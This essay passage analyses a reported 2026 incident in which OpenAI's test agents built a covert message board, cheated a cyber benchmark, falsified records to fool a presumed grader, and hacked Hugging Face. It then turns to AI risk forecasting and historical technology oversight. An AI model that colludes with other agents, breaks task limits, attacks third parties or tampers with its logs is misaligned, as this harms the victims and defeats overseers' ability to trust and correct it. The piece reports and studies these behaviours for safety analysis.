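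Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before they acted.

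Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's creators included impossible tasks unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. As a result, some very persistent agents had a lot of time and no legitimate way to succeed.

### How they coordinated

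The agents could all fetch software from a shared store inside OpenAI. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there. It worked out that it could leave messages for them there, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had a cheat that produced the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and stopped, but they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, but the agents spent the next several days trying to fool one, and attacked another company in the attempt.

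One agent took over the notes of the agent that had founded the message board and began handing out work. During its active periods, it issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents looked for those with little working time left and urged them to run experiments that would probably wreck their own tasks but produce information for the other agents.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Agents sought the company's private data to try to learn how the grader worked. When one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems the next morning, hundreds left their other work to join in. About 700 took part in total, running their own code on 41 of the company's machines and downloading four private code collections. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment.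 Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was.

### Who noticed

The victim discovered the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. The first warnings inside OpenAI came in May, when agents in training left one another notes in the same store.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
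| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team observes forbidden internet access and the message board at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared store | OpenAI takes the store offline and fixes the flaw, but the leaders responsible don't see what the messages mean |
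| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | It doesn't yet know whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI connects the two cases and tells Hugging Face |
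| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | |

The monitoring tools raised alarms, but the people who received them treated each one as a separate security problem. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that owners will shut down and redesign a misbehaving system long before it can do serious damage. OpenAI's staff found agents in control of internal software on 5 July, and the company restarted the tests two days later.

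### A badly run test, or a system with the wrong goal?

Many people blame the test, in which OpenAI set impossible tasks for a model it had trained to be extremely persistent, removed safeguards and left a shared store within reach. Yann LeCun, for example, complained about poor isolation. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's figures on the message board support this view. Tasks that no model has solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

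Other people blame the models, because the agents understood their instructions and put great effort into getting round them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last that people will get. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the piece, suggested a possibly simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. But this is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

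What the agents knew helps separate the two explanations. Fortune reported in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking, but the transcripts published in August contradict this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. A passage that a reader highlighted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes at least one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. So the setting didn't force every agent to join.

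Few agents refused, though. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of those on the board were there because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so this isn't the rate for its agents in general.

Concealment is harder to blame on a poorly secured test. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, not human staff, and they wrote openly about it in reasoning that people could read. That makes the behaviour much less sinister than a plot against OpenAI. But a record falsified to deceive a grader can also mislead any person who relies on it.

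Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents were pursuing anything beyond their scores. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to attack in the test. This counts against the most frightening interpretation, that a system seeks control over people, and fits the milder claim that a system can learn to prioritize its score over its instructions.

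OpenAI's analysis of the training supports that claim and shows that the two explanations overlap. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded. Rewards like this teach a model that breaking restrictions works. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of its systems became more common during one of the runs used to train the model, and that agents shared forbidden information with each other much more often. Faulty tests in training probably helped to produce the wrong goal, and a faulty test in July allowed the model to pursue it.

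If that is right, better test security would have prevented the break-in but left the tendency in the model. How much this matters depends on whether the tendency appears in ordinary use. OpenAI built a new evaluation after the incident and found that a model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and software that surround its public products. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. It also suggests that a model's good behaviour can depend heavily on those instructions and software, which is worrying if somebody uses the model without them.

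The independent evidence also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied a period that the company chose, and allowed it to redact confidential information, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. This is probably the most important question left, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks any full investigation should answer it.

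### Other companies, other tests

By December, Anthropic, Google and Meta had joined OpenAI in reporting that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, so that behaviour isn't limited to one unusual research model.

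At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, and that a harmful software package published by one model ran on 15 systems. The case for blaming the test is stronger here, because a model that is ordered to attack a practice target and unknowingly reaches a real one is following its instructions. Blaming the model would require evidence that it recognised a real organisation and carried on, or that it ignored a reason to stop.

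A simulation separates the two explanations better, because testers can give different models the same opportunity without exposing a real company. The UK AI Security Institute ran one on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on simulated targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. If the test alone explained the attacks, the two models should have completed them about equally often, but the newer one did so more than four times as often. Part of that gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model could attempt the same attack and fail.

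## How large is the risk, and can the estimates be calibrated?

The UK AI Security Institute could measure how often GPT-6 Astra made an unrequested attack by running the simulation many times and counting the attacks. No one can measure the chance of human extinction that way. When Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above ten per cent, he is reporting how confident he is, and a colleague with the same knowledge could say one per cent without having miscounted anything. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on AI and international relations, doesn't object to such numbers as long as everyone reads them as degrees of confidence rather than as lottery odds.

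Degrees of confidence are still worth comparing if the people who state them have the same outcome and period in mind, but often they don't.

### Ord's figures and the 2022 tournament

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. By his estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but a nuclear war that killed billions would not count as one if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

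Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on the same risks. It ran from June to October 2022 and included specialists in those risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, as Ezra Karger of the institute explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

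The superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, gave a median estimate of 4 per cent for the chance that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2.1 per cent for AI and 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens. The AI specialists put the risk from AI much higher, at 12 per cent.

Later accounts of the tournament often don't make clear which group they are quoting. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century as 0.38 per cent, which is the superforecasters' estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives it as roughly 3 per cent, which is the specialists' estimate.

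The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a debate among 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Debate barely changed either estimate. The participants looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. They were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave this a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon the harm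 would come.

### The latest surveys

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about a tenth responded, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses and published the results in September 2026. Frontier companies are probably under-represented, since they now publish less at these venues.

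Saeri and his co-authors used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Their 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. Each rated the severity of the risks they knew best, from a list of 24.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel made separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. In a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems make the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for scoring experts' predictions, is involved in that project, according to Harford's *The problem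 with P(doom)* (2026).

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | No date | 10% (median) |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if progress is slow | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% (median) |
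| Expert panel, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

The Delphi panel's figure is the highest and covers the shortest period, but the panel also set by far the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. It counted $100 billion of damage, which one very costly hurricane can do, whereas a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament meant some 800 million deaths. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. It estimated that pragmatic precautions would cut the figure for dangerous capabilities to 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that all these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

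The AI researchers' median answer was 10 per cent, but they disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter 25 per cent or more. The median had doubled from 5 per cent in a similar survey in 2023, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People like round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median directly from 5 to 10.

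Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The same researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. If two such similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, the phrasing could easily change an estimate of extinction risk too. Estimates also vary with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question, but people who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event.

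In both forecasting projects, the same forecasters estimated the risk from AI and the risk from all causes, so AI can be compared fairly with other dangers. The expert panel gave a 15 per cent chance that something would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and about 30 per cent if progress is slow. The AI forecasters put the risk from any cause at 8.5 per cent by 2050, compared with under 5 per cent for AI. By these estimates, AI is the greatest danger of the century if it develops quickly, and one of several if it doesn't.

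But it isn't always clear what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some members of the expert panel argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If a terrorist designs a virus with a model's help, one forecaster could count the deaths under AI and another under pathogens.

A low forecast is also a poor argument against regulation, because it may already assume that governments will regulate. A reader commenting on Hanania's article noted that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict the technology. The expert panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

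The most recent survey, by the online publication Cybernews, questioned only 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. These answers can't be compared with the others because "very plausible" could mean 10 per cent to one person and 70 per cent to another.

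### What individuals say

Hubinger's estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes his qualification that "the risk from present models is low". Some journalists also cut his time frame by more than half, which makes the same probability a much stronger claim. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary above it says "this decade", and The Irish Times gave the deadline as the next football World Cup, in 2030.

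Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk sensibly. *We're all going to die?* lists 20 per cent for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei. Scott Alexander puts it between one in five and one in three, but Pinker notes that Alexander has given no dates. That makes it hard to tell whether Alexander is more worried than Hubinger. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year comes to nearly 10 per cent over ten years and 26 per cent over thirty, so the two men may not disagree.

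Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, thinks the superforecasters are probably closest. But she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that everyone is "clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from the numbers.

### Scoring a forecaster

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rains on the days given a 30 per cent chance. The Brier score is a common way to score individual forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25.

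Here are two invented forecasters, Ann and Ben, with four questions:

| Event | Happened? | Ann's forecast | Ann's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company postpones a new model | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| A court fines an AI developer | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| A model passes a difficult test | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 0% | 1 |
| A parliament passes an AI law | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
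| Average | | | 0.065 | | 0.25 |

Ben was exactly right three times out of four, but because of his one confident mistake he does no better overall than someone who knows nothing. Ann, who was never certain, does much better. Four questions are far too few to show whether she is calibrated. To test that, she would have to give dozens of forecasts of 20 per cent and check whether about a fifth of those events happened.

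This scoring method doesn't work for extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 per cent chance by 2036 and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If people survive, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.000001, where lower is better. If people don't survive, nobody calculates the scores. The lower forecast therefore gets the better score whenever anyone can calculate it, even if 10 per cent was the better estimate. Ten years of survival would also be only weak evidence for the lower forecast. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should still give the first a 47 per cent chance of being right afterwards.

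### What forecasters can be scored on

Forecasts of smaller and nearer events can be scored. The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The experts saw a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16 per cent by then.

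The Delphi panel was more pessimistic. It put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 per cent by 2030, with the same financial threshold and a far higher one for deaths. It also gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030, which implies that, on average, at least 1.8 of them would do so. That average holds even if the risks are connected, although a single disaster could count under several of them. If no catastrophe of this size happens by then, the panel will look too pessimistic. That wouldn't settle the matter, because connected risks can all fail to materialise together, and experts could argue for years about what counts as comparable harm to society.

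Forecasts are easier to score when the questions are worded precisely. On 12 June 2026, just after the expert panel had answered, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as the government restriction that the panel had been asked to predict, although it looks very similar, because the question was about restrictions on a model's initial release and Anthropic had already released both models.

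Some evidence already suggests that experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of the institute's experts who consider "technology of the century" the most likely description of AI rose from 38 to 53 per cent between the first and eighth rounds of questions. AI Impacts found a similar shift in its surveys, where respondents' date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2059 in 2022 to 2042 in late 2024.

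Underestimating progress matters for the estimates of catastrophe, because the panel thinks rapid progress is about five times as dangerous as slow progress over the century. If a person raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 50 per cent, and we ignore anything between rapid and slow, the panel's figures imply that the risk by 2100 rises from 3.6 to 6 per cent. That is a large increase, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent, so people who agree about the speed of AI can still disagree widely about its danger.

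Skill at forecasting short-range questions also may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. We would if large disasters are mostly bigger versions of small ones. But if a capable system behaves well until it can win, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a forecaster could have an excellent record until the disaster.

### Choosing what to count

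Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for the case at hand. Those similar events are called the reference class. In *Forecasting AI Overview*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt introduces his own attempt at this, using historical catastrophes and extinctions as the reference class.

No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, but that doesn't make the base rate zero. Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. It starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After *n* real cases without a catastrophe, the estimated probability of one in the next case is 1/(*n* + 2).

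Suppose AI belongs with 100 major technologies, from the plough to the jet engine, none of which caused a global catastrophe. The rule gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose AI belongs with only three technologies that could have caused one, say nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer. The rule gives 1/5, or 20 per cent. The history is the same in both calculations, but the result depends on deciding in advance whether AI is more like a plough or a bomb, which is what people wanted to learn from the base rate.

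Applying the same rule to years instead of technologies gives yet another answer. By 2026 the world had gone 81 years since Hiroshima without a global nuclear catastrophe, so the rule gives about an 11 per cent chance of one in the next ten years.

The lack of extinctions in the historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. Survivors can only observe a history without extinction, whether the danger was always small or they were lucky. This matters less for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, because survivors can record them.

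### The case against p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers at all. In their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), they argue that a probability needs support from either a good reference class or a reliable theory, and that extinction by AI has neither. They reject animal extinctions as a reference class because these provide no evidence about whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

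Physicists had a reliable theory for assessing one feared risk of nuclear weapons, but nobody has comparable equations for predicting whether a trained AI system will seek power. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how, in 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it.

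Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a democracy, a government that forbids people to publish a model's weights owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. This is a good argument against basing a burdensome rule on a single estimate, but a weaker one against considering the risk at all. They concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on.

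Two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse criticise p(doom) in a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they want anyone who states a risk to spell out the path to disaster and the assumptions behind the calculation. They also think human extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. Their main example is a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to rule out ways that AI could cause extinction.

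The two writers say RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because existing working warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, but not everyone. But RAND considered extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced enormous quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could commandeer so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. A partial answer is that warheads need uranium or plutonium, and inspectors know how to look for the plants that produce them. But secret gas production is hard to hide too. In the 2010s, scientists detected illegal production of the banned gas CFC-11 by measuring the air. A study of this kind can only rule out paths to extinction, and can't show whether the probability of a remaining path is one in ten or one in a billion.

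A nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable even if some people survived it, and a threshold lower than extinction also gives forecasters more to work with. But a question about the death of a tenth of humanity would miss a disaster that the AI Impacts question counts, in which people live on but permanently lose control of their future.

Harford complains that a number can be accurate and still useless. He retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They gave little thought to what form it would take, which turned out to include laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't work out from a p(doom) of 10 per cent whether to guard laboratories, power stations or the AI companies.

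Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a decision implies an estimate of the risk even when nobody states one. Suppose a minister rejects a rule that would cost £1 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing £1 trillion. The rule would be worth its cost if the risk were above 0.2 per cent, so the minister is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or the rule less effective than promised. Stating that assumption would at least let other people challenge it.

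The reply is sound, but it only requires the minister to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.2 per cent. Another of Hanania's readers suggests that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies, and in this example they do. The approach works less well when the loss is close to infinite. As Homeland Security News Wire points out, almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. If the disaster would cost a million trillion pounds, the rule pays for itself at a risk of two in a billion, and no forecaster has a record that could distinguish that risk from zero.

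## How were earlier dangerous technologies watched, restricted or halted?

Governments have often had to deal with dangers that nobody could quantify. In 1974 biologists didn't know whether moving genes between species might start an epidemic, and in 2011 German ministers had no reliable estimate of the chance of a serious reactor accident. The five cases below can be compared by what people feared, what they watched, who had to report, what triggered action, what it cost and how it turned out.

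### Aviation

For a long time, the main way to prevent plane crashes was to study earlier ones, though this approach usually means that someone dies before a problem is fixed. US airlines must report an accident immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the cause and recommends changes but can't make rules or fine anyone.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots. AOPA, an association of American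 aircraft owners and pilots, adds that the airline, United, had reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

The FAA then paid NASA to set up a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA doesn't license or punish pilots, and its analysts remove anything that would identify the person reporting. People who report also get limited immunity from FAA penalties, which covers honest mistakes but not crimes or accidents. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of reports don't involve a broken rule, so immunity isn't the only motive for reporting.

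The system now receives around 10,000 reports a month. From 2.3 million reports so far, NASA's analysts have sent about 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, roughly one for every 280 reports. An alert doesn't oblige anyone to act, and an official evaluation mentioned in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* found that the alert process needed improvement. But the reports helped produce lasting changes, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

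The reporting system is cheap compared with a crash. AOPA reports that its budget had been flat since 1997, even as the number of reports kept breaking records. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Fatal airline crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, but that is partly because of better engines, instruments and training.

Information about a danger also helps only if someone acts on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair, and in March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had estimated the risk but had not decided in advance how much risk would ground the fleet.

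### Medicines

Drug regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it because trials may be too small or too short to reveal all its harms. In the United States, manufacturers must report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), within 15 days if the effect is serious and unexpected. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

This works well when a drug causes something unusual, such as liver failure in healthy young adults, but badly when it causes more of something common. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, partly because it was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Over the next five years tens of millions of people took it, and some had heart attacks, as some people their age do without the drug.

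The first strong warning about Vioxx came in 2000 from a trial of more than 8,000 patients. Twenty people on Vioxx had heart attacks, including three whom the published paper left out, compared with four on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA couldn't simply order a new warning, and negotiating one took until April 2002.

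In a later trial that did have a placebo group, 46 of 1,287 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event over about three years, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Doctors hadn't noticed the danger because each treated too few patients to see it. A doctor with 60 patients on Vioxx would have seen about two of these events in three years instead of one, and could not have told which patient the drug had harmed.

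David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to demand new studies and warnings after a drug's approval. Surveillance eventually worked, but the harm came to light through a controlled trial that Merck had started to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel.

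### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. No law backed the request, but laboratories seem to have complied. The pause was narrow and short, and the letter included a plan to end it by holding an international meeting.

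That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people, most of them scientists, agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The participants ruled out the most dangerous experiments. They left deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, off the agenda.

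The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories it funded had to set up safety committees and report accidents, while companies followed the rules voluntarily. The system depended heavily on honesty. In 1977 a team in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the institutes hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the material, but the public found out only months later, from a journalist at *Science*.

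Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the feared risks were real. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began relaxing the guidelines at the end of the 1970s and kept doing so as more evidence came in. The guidelines had delayed some research, mainly on tumour viruses, and required some expensive laboratories, but they didn't cripple the field. American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, only eight years after the letter.

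No bacterium of the kind Berg's colleagues feared has caused a known outbreak. That could mean the precautions worked or that they were never needed, and the mouse experiment suggests much of the fear was exaggerated. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it. But in 1974 nobody had yet done the experiment, and a seven-month pause was a short delay for finding out how to do such work safely.

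### Nuclear materials

After 1945, people feared that many more states would build atomic bombs. Hatz recounts that the first American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, went much further than inspection and would have handed uranium and all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Hatz also reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons.

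Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check the amounts against the operators' records. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. Safeguards cost the agency roughly €150 million a year, and states also have to accept foreign inspectors in sensitive plants. Klyman and Piliero say the United States makes the agency's job easier through agreements under which nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves.

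South Africa is the most successful case of nuclear inspection. It built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors compared years of operating records from its enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing. But South Africa wanted to be believed, so it gave inspectors far more access than the rules required.

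Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its main nuclear centre about twice a year during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at the same site. The agency learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, it began looking for undeclared work, using satellite images and traces of dust, and in 1997 it introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

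The new methods had already exposed North Korea in 1992, when samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, although it had admitted doing so only once. The agency reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. Better inspection would have made little difference to the outcome, because the powers on the council never agreed on a response that stopped the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

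### Germany's reactors

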